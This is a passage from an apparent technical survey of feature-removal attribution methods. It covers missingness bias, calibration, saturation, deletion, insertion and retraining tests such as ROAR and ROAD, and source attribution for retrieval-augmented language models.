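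- two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA), with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct;
- three tables of patient data (PhysioNet, Breast Cancer and CTG, which contains fetal heart recordings), with XGBoost, a decision-tree method.

The results for brain MRI, where the classifier distinguishes three types of tumour from healthy scans, were as follows.

| Method | Bias |
|---|---|
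| Original classifier, black patches | 0.170 |
| Patches filled with the mean colour | 0.097 |
| Attention masking | 0.150 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 |
| MCal | 0.0088 |
| Retraining with missing patches | 0.00067 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, which never changes the top class, so it can't affect this measure. The small difference from 0.170 probably comes from different random removals.

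MCal removed about 95% of the bias, but retraining left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal did. On several other datasets, MCal did better than retraining. That comparison favours MCal because it used a separate calibrator for each removal rate, while the retrained model was a single network trained with each feature removed half of the time. When MCal used a single calibrator for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining.

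Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the output. The bias figures alone are weak evidence, because shifting the logits until the class frequencies match would lower the measured bias even if the individual predictions were no better. Accuracy is a better test, and it was higher with calibration at every removal rate on the datasets they plotted. This suggests that much of the evidence remains in the logits. They didn't test MCal on ImageNet, where W would have a million entries and could easily overfit.

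If each removal rate has its own calibrator, the two coalitions in a marginal contribution may use different calibrators, and the change in output then includes the effect of switching between them. For Shapley values, this probably does little harm to the ranking, because every patch is equally likely to be the one added when the calibrator changes.

### Why did masking help so little on brain scans?

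Attention masking lowered the bias on brain MRI only from 0.170 to 0.150. This small reduction is surprising after the ImageNet results and counts against the claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that transformers can discard tokens without causing missingness bias.

Much of the gap may come from the studies' different baselines. Jain and colleagues mainly compared a transformer with deleted tokens to a ResNet with black patches. Sridhar and colleagues started from a transformer with black patches, so their baseline already included any advantage of the architecture. The closest match in the ImageNet study is the comparison of the two removal methods on the same transformer, where the improvement was also smaller.

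How much of the image is removed probably matters too. The brain MRI figures are averages over removal rates up to 15/16, and the highest rate leaves about 12 of 196 patches. Covert and colleagues found that attention masking without fine-tuning works badly when so few patches remain.

The number of classes could also play a part. With 1,000 classes, a classifier can spread its mistakes widely, whereas with four, a modest shift towards "healthy" can greatly change how often each class is predicted. Some of that shift might be reasonable, since a scan whose tumour is hidden looks healthier. But retraining almost eliminated the bias on the same scans, so the shift isn't an inevitable result of losing evidence. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on the variety of the data and the architecture. Testing both removal methods on the same transformer, at the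 same removal rates and on both kinds of image, would help to answer this question.

### Calibrated confidence

A classifier can choose the right class for a partial image and still give it a misleading probability. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so classes given 80% are correct 80% of the time. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) study how removing features affects calibration.

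They measure how much a set S of visible features reduces the model's average loss, compared with having nothing visible. If Y is the true class and f_S the model's output when only S is visible, this gain is

$$\text{gain}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the true class frequencies P_Y when no features are visible. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the true class. The third is the calibration error. Two equally informative sets of features can therefore get different gains if the model is badly calibrated on one of them.

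This result concerns averages over a dataset. For single images, Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where CE_max is the largest calibration error over all coalitions. This bound is too loose to be useful. For 95% confidence, the square root alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4 anyway.

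ReCalX, a remedy for missingness bias, is a version of temperature scaling that uses a different temperature for each range of removal rates. The temperatures were fitted to the true labels of 200 images, with ten partial copies of each image per range. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with removed pixels set to zero, the largest calibration error at any removal rate was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only to complete images, raised it to 0.306, and ReCalX lowered it to 0.0078.

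ReCalX also made explanations more stable. When Decker and colleagues changed the input images very slightly, LIME's scores for the transformer changed by 1.155 on average with ReCalX and by 1.498 without it. But ReCalX can't correct the drift towards wrong classes, because it divides all the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order. If a ResNet has labelled an image of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", the label stays the same and only its probability changes.

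### A longer plateau

Several of these remedies train a model to keep its prediction when features are missing. This should worsen saturation, because the output then stays flat for longer as we remove patches.

Three studies have measured some of this effect. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the patches missing, it kept its predictions through many more removals. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal most lowered a text classifier's confidence, removing between 5 and 50% of the text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, confidence fell by an average of 55.8 percentage points with standard training and 31.6 with Counterfactual Training. Sridhar and colleagues also found that removing the top-ranked patches of brain scans lowered confidence less after calibration.

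A longer plateau isn't necessarily a worse description of the model. The original ResNet's plateau was short largely because black squares disrupted its predictions. Correcting this reveals redundancy that was already there. Hase and colleagues similarly attribute the larger drops under standard training to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find removals that push confidence to an extreme.

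But training can also add redundancy, as with the earlier surrogate that recognises a dog from ten patches when the original model needs 60. None of these studies measures how much redundancy training adds, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. If the dog covers 120 patches, then by the threshold formulas the Banzhaf value of each dog patch falls from about 0.07 in the original to about 10^−23 in the surrogate, while its Shapley value remains 1/120. Leave-one-out gives zero for both models. Fine-tuning could therefore correct the missingness bias in LIME's samples but leave LIME with almost nothing to measure.

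The risk should be smaller with MCal, because the network is frozen and can't learn to recognise new details. Its affine map can only make better use of evidence already in the logits. Calibrating confidence may even shorten the plateau. If a two-class model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on half-empty images but is right less often than that, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability to about 0.91, so the curve starts to fall earlier.

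Comparing the original and the surrogate on the same coalitions can show whether the surrogate created the plateau. For ViT-S, Jain and colleagues found that retraining hardly changed how many patches could be removed before the predictions changed, so its plateau comes mostly from the original model. The comparison is less conclusive when the surrogate's output stays flat and the original's falls, because the missing patches may be distorting the original's output, or the original may depend on patches that the surrogate has learned to do without.

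## Testing attributions by removing features

Researchers usually test an attribution by removing features again, because nobody knows the correct scores to compare it with. If a method ranks the dog's ear highly, hiding the ear should change the classifier's output more than hiding a piece of carpet does. The test needs its own removal rule, so missingness bias and saturation can distort the test as well as the scores.

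### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests along with RISE. The *deletion* test removes patches one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the class probability after each removal. The *insertion* test starts with nothing visible and reveals the patches in the same order. The result of each test is the average height of its curve. If T_k is the set of the k highest-scoring patches, then

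$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(D \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(T_k)$$

A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on the order of the patches. A random order gives the same average score in both tests, which is the mean height of the random-removal curve.

The threshold classifier outputs 1 when at least t of the object's m patches are visible. It shows how much saturation limits what a good ranking can achieve.

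| Object patches m | Needed t | Random order, either test | Best possible deletion | Best possible insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

For the large, redundant object in the top row, even a perfect ranking raises the insertion score only 0.07 above that of a random order, which also soon reveals six object patches. A perfect ranking can improve the deletion score more, because it removes no background patches first. But it still has to remove 55 patches before the output changes, so the score can't fall below 0.28. Leave-one-out gives every patch in this row a score of zero, so all the patches tie, and breaking the tie at random gives a deletion score of 0.90.

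Covert and colleagues ran both tests on vision transformers. They compared ViT Shapley, their trained explainer network, with ten other methods on 1,000 test images from ImageNette and 1,000 abnormal X-rays from MURA. They used the surrogate with attention masking to compute the outputs for partial images. The table shows some of the results, including a third measure, faithfulness, for which higher is better. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the network with modified gradient rules.

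| Method | ImageNette: insertion | ImageNette: deletion | ImageNette: faithfulness | MURA: insertion | MURA: deletion | MURA: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.680 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.631 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.703 | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.403 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.201 |
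| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.308 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |

The insertion scores on ImageNette all lie between 0.914 and 0.985. A mean probability can't exceed 1, so no ranking can beat the random order by more than 0.049, and ViT Shapley beats it by 0.034. The deletion scores differ more. ViT Shapley lowers the score from the random order's 0.951 to 0.691, while leave-one-out lowers it only to 0.917. On MURA, where the output falls sooner under random removal, ViT Shapley lowers the deletion score from 0.847 to 0.307.

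The two datasets differ in too many ways to show that saturation causes this compression. Results for smaller transformers on ImageNette are better evidence, because the photographs stay the same.

| Network | Random deletion | Leave-one-out: lead over random | ViT Shapley: lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.907 | 0.170 | 0.450 |
| ViT-Small | 0.934 | 0.079 | 0.343 |
| ViT-Base | 0.951 | 0.034 | 0.260 |

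Larger networks have longer plateaus, and both methods lose some of their lead as the plateau grows. Leave-one-out loses 80% of its lead between the smallest and largest of these networks, and ViT Shapley loses 42%. We would expect this pattern if saturation were the cause.

But the comparison also favours ViT Shapley in one respect. Covert and colleagues trained ViT Shapley on the outputs of the same surrogate that the test uses, but computed the leave-one-out and RISE scores by setting patches to zero. Some of ViT Shapley's lead could therefore come from matching the test's removal rule. It also had no lead on the insertion test for Oxford-IIIT Pets, where it scored 0.945 and RISE scored 0.946.

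### Comparing score sizes with output changes

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the scores. *Sensitivity-n* tests it by removing a random set R of n patches and comparing the fall in output with the sum of the patches' scores a_i. Repeating this for many sets of the same size gives a correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{|R| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in R} a_i,\;\; v(D) - v(D \setminus R)\Big)$$

*Faithfulness* is the same correlation computed over sets of all sizes, with every size equally likely. Covert and colleagues used 1,000 random sets per image for faithfulness, and 1,000 per image at each size from 14 to 182 for sensitivity-n.

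Leave-one-out has a built-in advantage on sensitivity-n when n is small. If the test and the method use the same removal rule, the fall in output at n = 1 is the leave-one-out score, so the correlation is exactly 1. When a few patches are removed, their separate effects still roughly add up. The scores on a saturated image are tiny, but this doesn't matter because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In the threshold example, every fall would be zero and the correlation undefined, but a real classifier's output changes slightly when each patch is removed, and leave-one-out measures those changes well.

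Covert and colleagues report that leave-one-out did best at large subset sizes and ViT Shapley did best overall. The first result makes sense if subset size counts the patches left visible, so that a large subset means few removals. This reading is an inference, since their formula counts the removed patches instead.

Much of the gap between the faithfulness scores of leave-one-out (0.140) and ViT Shapley (0.711) on ImageNette probably arises because the measure pools sets of different sizes. A useless method that gives every patch a score of 1 would still get a positive correlation, because its scores sum to the number of patches removed and the output tends to fall as more patches are removed. Nine of the 11 methods scored between 0.68 and 0.72, including SmoothGrad, which did no better than a random order on insertion or deletion. The two exceptions, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients,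 give both positive and negative scores, so their sums grow less reliably with the number of patches.

Explaining the wrong classes exposes this weakness. As the dog disappears, the probability of "parachute" tends to rise, so a map of positive scores gets a negative correlation. Averaged over the wrong classes on ImageNette, RISE scored −0.681, SmoothGrad −0.683 and leave-one-out −0.017, while ViT Shapley still scored 0.672. The 0.672 is much stronger evidence for ViT Shapley than the 0.711. Sensitivity-n avoids the problem because it computes each correlation over sets of the same size.

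### Removing features and retraining

In all these tests, the output could change because the classifier has never processed such partial images. ROAR (remove and retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), addresses this by training a new network for each test:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each image, starting with the highest scores, with a constant value.
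3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The procedure is repeated at several removal rates, with five training runs for each method and rate. The faster accuracy falls as the removal rate rises, the better the attribution.

Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar to the network, but the test then evaluates a new network instead of the classifier whose predictions the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures how well a method finds features important to the dataset rather than to the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their ears. A correct attribution marks the ears as important, so the test removes them. The new network can learn to recognise dogs by their tails instead, and its high accuracy makes the attribution look wrong.

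Redundancy in the data can therefore make ROAR fail even if the original classifier uses no redundant evidence. Its inventors acknowledged that, with completely redundant features, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

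Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best in that experiment, perhaps because their maps are smooth. Another method that had scored slightly worse matched them once its maps were smoothed too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than it can infer the contents of a large hole. Removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out compact regions and so destroys more information, whether or not the map describes the classifier better.

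### What the shape of a hole reveals

Retraining also lets the network learn from where features were removed. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test replaces it with a grey hole. The retrained network can use the hole's position to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and the test scores the attribution poorly.

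Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks, which are black-and-white images that show which pixels an attribution method would remove. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

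Their analysis splits the information that an altered image x′ carries about the class C. If M is the mask and I stands for mutual information, then

$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(x'; C \mid M)}_{\text{from the remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M; C)}_{\text{from the mask}} - \underbrace{I(M; C \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

The first term is what the test should measure. The last term is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the removed region is filled with a constant colour, the altered image already shows the mask, so this correction is zero and the result includes all the leaked information.

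To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Since neighbours may be missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together as one system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. They also add a little random noise so that the network can't identify the filled pixels by their exact averages.

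They then checked whether different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods in the same order. They compared the ranking from removing the most important pixels first with the ranking from removing the least important first. They also compared rankings from a retrained network with rankings from the original. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Comparison | Constant filling | Neighbour filling |
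|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also tests the original classifier rather than a retrained one, which answers the objection from *GANMEX*.

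Agreement between versions of the test doesn't prove that either is right, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found a preference for blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which may add to the preference because it restores scattered pixels well but the middle of a large hole badly. This filling can also put back removed evidence, as an inpainter does.

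Covert and colleagues found signs of leakage in their own results. When they retrained a transformer on ImageNette with the important patches set to zero, accuracy fell faster for several other methods than for ViT Shapley. They had computed the attributions for each image's true class, even in the test set, so the positions of the zeroed patches and the shape they formed could reveal the label.

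They then repeated the retraining without position embeddings. The transformer could still detect that some patches were blank, but not where they were. ViT Shapley now produced the fastest fall when few patches were missing. This supports the leakage explanation but does not quite prove it, because a transformer without position embeddings also loses legitimate information about how a dog's parts fit together.

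### Keeping the important features instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason ROAR can rate good attributions poorly. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes those with strongly negative scores last, even though they can be very informative.

Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", so the probability of "dog" is 0.73. Revealing a patch of fur raises both logits to 2.5, and the probability falls to 0.5. The fur supports "dog" but supports "cat" more, so its score for "dog" is negative. In a task with many classes, such a patch would help a new network distinguish animals from trucks, but ROAR leaves it in the image.

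Cai and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the features. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal on every dataset. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three on STL-10 but last on MNIST. When Cai and colleagues reversed the test, keeping the top 10% of features and counting higher accuracy as better, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

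They also proposed a faster version, KAFT-C, which fine-tunes only the original network's final classification layer on a tenth of the training data. It is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and because the other layers are frozen, it stays closer to the classifier that the attributions explain.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these tests. First, Cai and colleagues treat Integrated Gradients winning as a sign that the new tests work, because in theory it should beat the other two methods. But a test of attributions should be able to contradict the theory. Second, the shape of the kept features can reveal the class, just as the shape of a hole can. This leakage counts in a method's favour here, whereas in ROAR it counts against the method. Freezing most of the network probably limits the effect, though Cai and colleagues don't measure it.

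The rankings also depend on the network. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues ran KAFT-C alongside a removal version that ranks features by absolute score, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on Swin-T, a transformer. A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both networks. Cai and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients scored poorly on Swin-T because its path had a long saturated stretch or because opposite effects cancelled.

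### Does the test favour its own kind?

A test that removes features may favour some methods simply because they also remove features. Covert and colleagues acknowledge the connection between such tests and methods. A greedy search such as MoXI comes close to optimising the test score directly. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang showing that such optimisation can produce removal orders that score well without reflecting how the model behaves.

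The results above don't fit the simplest version of this objection. LRP removes no features, yet it has better deletion scores than leave-one-out and RISE on both ImageNette and MURA, so removing features is clearly not enough for a method to score well. But ViT Shapley, which performed best, uses the same removal rule and surrogate as the test, so its result needs a separate check.

Covert and colleagues also tested the attributions with a separate evaluator, a network trained to classify partial images directly rather than to copy the original classifier's predictions. When they removed patches in order of importance, the evaluator's accuracy again fell fastest with ViT Shapley's ranking, so the method's lead doesn't come from a quirk of the surrogate. The check is only partly independent, because the surrogate and the evaluator both learned from randomly masked images from the same dataset,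 and their ideal outputs are nearly the same if the original classifier is accurate.

### Birds with removable parts

Another way to meet the objection is to build images whose important parts are known in advance. Covert and colleagues decided against such tests because they show what a model should use, which may differ from what it does use. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tried to test for both. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene without it, which left no hole to fill.

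Half of the training images lacked a random number of parts, so a bird without a beak was a familiar input. The network learned to spread its prediction equally over all species with the remaining parts.

Two of the benchmark's measures are relevant to the circularity objection. *Single deletion* removes each part in turn and compares the fall in the logit with the part's attribution, using a rank correlation rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relation. The *controlled synthetic data check* uses the list of species to work out which sets of parts are sufficient to identify a bird, then measures how much of such a set the attribution highlights, without removing anything. LIME has no single-deletion score because it gave only a yes-or-no map in this benchmark.

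| Method | Single deletion: VGG16 | Single deletion: ResNet-50 | Single deletion: ViT-B/16 | Sufficient parts: VGG16 | Sufficient parts: ResNet-50 | Sufficient parts: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
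| LIME | – | – | – | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The removal-based methods have no consistent advantage. LIME does well at finding sufficient parts, but RISE does worse than Integrated Gradients on all three networks, possibly because its maps are too coarse for small parts such as eyes. On single deletion, RISE is the best of these methods for the transformer but close to useless for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods find the important areas fairly well but don't reliably show how important each one is. The benchmark didn't include leave-one-out or Shapley values, so it can't confirm ViT Shapley's lead.

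The ranking of the methods changes between networks here too. Averaged over all the measures, Grad-CAM came first on VGG16 with 0.86 but scored only 0.66 on the transformer. Chance differences in training are unlikely to explain a change that large, because when Hesse and colleagues trained networks a second time and tested two other methods, the averages moved by at most 0.039.

Single deletion has its own problem because its reference scores are leave-one-out scores for whole parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the parts as if the network processed them separately. But the birds' parts are highly redundant. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so the other four parts still determine the species about 86% of the time when the tail is removed, and about 96% of the time when the eyes are removed. In those cases, an ideal network would be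 as certain as before, and the probability wouldn't change. The measure uses logits, which can still fall, but how far they fall may depend more on accidents of training than on the evidence in each part.

Removing the parts in every combination would account for this redundancy. Five parts have only 32 combinations, all in-distribution for the network, so computing exact Shapley values would take 32 rendered images per bird. However, a test that used these values as its reference would favour methods that estimate Shapley values.

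## Redundant features in text, tables and model components

The arithmetic of redundancy is the same for features other than image patches. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a language model answers a question from documents that a search system has put in its prompt. The features are the documents, and v(S) is usually the probability of the model's original answer when the prompt contains only the documents in S.

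### Several documents with the same answer

Suppose any one of r documents is enough for the answer, so v(S) is 1 if S contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. This is the threshold example with m = r and t = 1, so the earlier formulas give each document a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(r−1), a Shapley value of 1/r and, if r ≥ 2, a leave-one-out score of 0.

| Documents with the answer | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
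|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/512 | 1/10 |

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapt LIME to this setting. They usually treat each sentence of the context as a feature, delete a random half of the sentences, and record the probability of the original response. After repeating this several times, they fit a sparse linear model to the log-odds and use its coefficients as scores. With enough samples and no sparsity penalty, the coefficients would be the Banzhaf values of the log-odds.

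Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method on two language models and three datasets, covering question answering and news summaries. With only 32 random deletions per response, it found influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out, which needs a separate run for every sentence. So few deletions are enough because most responses depend on only a handful of sentences. But they counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two. Under this leave-one-out test, two sentences that state the same fact could both count as irrelevant, because removing one leaves the other in place.

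They expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. The r-document example shows how badly. If a fair coin decides whether each document stays, the output has a variance of 2^(−r)(1 − 2^(−r)), and each document's linear term explains 4^(−r) of it. The share that the best linear model explains is therefore

$$\frac{r \cdot 4^{-r}}{2^{-r}(1 - 2^{-r})} = \frac{r}{2^r - 1}$$

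When any one of several identical documents is enough to support the output, and each is deleted with probability one half, a linear model can explain two thirds of the variance in the output for two documents but only 16% for five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the linear model on deletions that it wasn't fitted to, but a small check could easily miss the problem. With five copies, a random deletion removes all of them only once in 32 tries on average, so 32 deletions have a 36% chance of never showing the drop in the output.

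### Duplicates, complements and chains

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on questions with ten documents each, five of them relevant. Ten documents form only 1,024 coalitions, so they could compute exact Shapley values. They also searched all sets of k documents for the set whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the original answer, and measured the share of each method's top k documents that belonged to that set. The shares for Mistral-7B on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset were as follows.

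| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, exact | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite, 100 samples | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 samples | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Leave-one-out did clearly worse, as expected if the relevant documents overlap. ContextCite matched the Shapley values even though it samples coalitions of about half the documents. This is probably because there are so few documents that those coalitions often lack most of the relevant ones.

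A second experiment used questions about invented places, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. In one set of 20 questions, two of the ten documents were near-duplicates that each contained the answer. The duplicate that came first in the prompt consistently got the higher score, even when Nematov and colleagues swapped the two. In their example about greetings in "Blimpton", the model's answer copied the wording of whichever duplicate came first. This probably explains at least part of the difference in scores, because v(S) measures the probability of that exact wording, and the copied document supports it better than the other one does.

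Nematov and colleagues also point out that the scores alone don't show whether documents are duplicates or each supply half of the answer. An idealised case with two documents, A and B, and v(∅) = 0 shows why.

| Relation | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Leave-one-out, each | Banzhaf and Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each has half of the answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
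| Neither is any use alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same in every row, while leave-one-out gives three different results. Leave-one-out is therefore a poor measure of whether a document matters, but reporting it next to a Shapley value helps show how the documents are related.

When the answer required combining two documents, every method gave a higher score to the one that stated the answer directly. Nematov and colleagues consider this an error. In their example, one document says that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor on a planet, and the other gives her name and salary. The model could produce nearly the whole answer from the second document alone, so the unequal scores may be correct for this value function.

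### Copies in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often real documents repeat facts, which invented duplicates don't show. It used questions about long reports, papers and slides, for which earlier annotators had marked where the answer appears. In 19.5% of a test sample, the document also stated a required fact somewhere else, often in a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. A language model identified these copies, and a human check of 60 questions suggested that it missed some.

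Models received six pages at a time, with the relevant lines covered by grey boxes or, for a text-only model, replaced with the word "masked". The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Copy present: marked location hidden | Copy present: all known locations hidden | No copy: marked location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
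| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers with a copy present, but the pattern is the same in all four. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed few answers, so the larger drop in the second column isn't just from hiding more of the page. Some answers in the second column survived because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

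Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a copy was present, the marked passage scored about a third of what it scored when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of a single, unrepeated passage. This agrees fairly well with the r-document example, where two copies get 1/2 each and three copies get 1/4 or 1/3 each.

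When the input repeats information, the model can compensate for a hidden copy by using another. Hiding every copy reveals this compensation but doesn't show which copy the model used originally. If two passages state the same number, the model can still answer when either one is hidden but not when both are, whichever passage it used when it had both.

### A copy in the model's memory

Deleting a passage from the input does not remove a fact that the model learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing a retrieved passage. They changed a value in the passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. They counted an answer as memory-based if it repeated the old value, and as based on the passages if it gave the new one. The share of memory-based claims ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models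 to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether leave-one-out scores for the passages could separate the two kinds of claim. They used the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks two randomly chosen claims, one of each kind, in the right order. Chance is 0.5, and leave-one-out reached only 0.541 to 0.667. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. They note that even this comparison measures what information the model had, which may differ from what it used.

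Here the model uses its memory to compensate for missing documents. This affects Shapley values too, because the model can use its memory in every coalition, including the empty one. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 without any documents and 0.95 with all of them, the documents' Shapley values add up to only 0.05. This total correctly shows that the documents added little, but it doesn't show that the model ignored them.

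Answering from memory is easy to confuse with reading a remaining copy of the original value. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles. Some titles still contained the original value, so a model that read it there seemed to be answering from memory. Changing the titles as well roughly halved the measured rates.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

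Removing single words raises a further problem, because words depend on their neighbours. Take the sentence "The film was not good".

- *Deleting* "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "film" leaves a broken sentence. Either way, every later word moves forward one position.
- *Masking* puts a special token in the word's place, or blocks attention to it. This keeps the other words in position, but the gap may be unfamiliar to the model.
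- *Replacing* "good" with "long" keeps the grammar and the positions, but adds a claim that the original sentence didn't make.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words instead of sentences as features, their linear model predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest this may be because a response depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Deleting a random half of the words also rarely leaves a readable text, whereas deleting a random half of the sentences often does.

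Even two replacements of the same kind can give different results. Abbas and colleagues moved the dates in the passages by different amounts and measured how often the model still gave the original date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The passages seem to matter less as the replacements become less plausible, probably because the models then rely more on memory. About a quarter of the 14B model's answers included both dates and a comment that the source seemed wrong. The replacement therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as removing a fact.

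### Image patches in vision-language models

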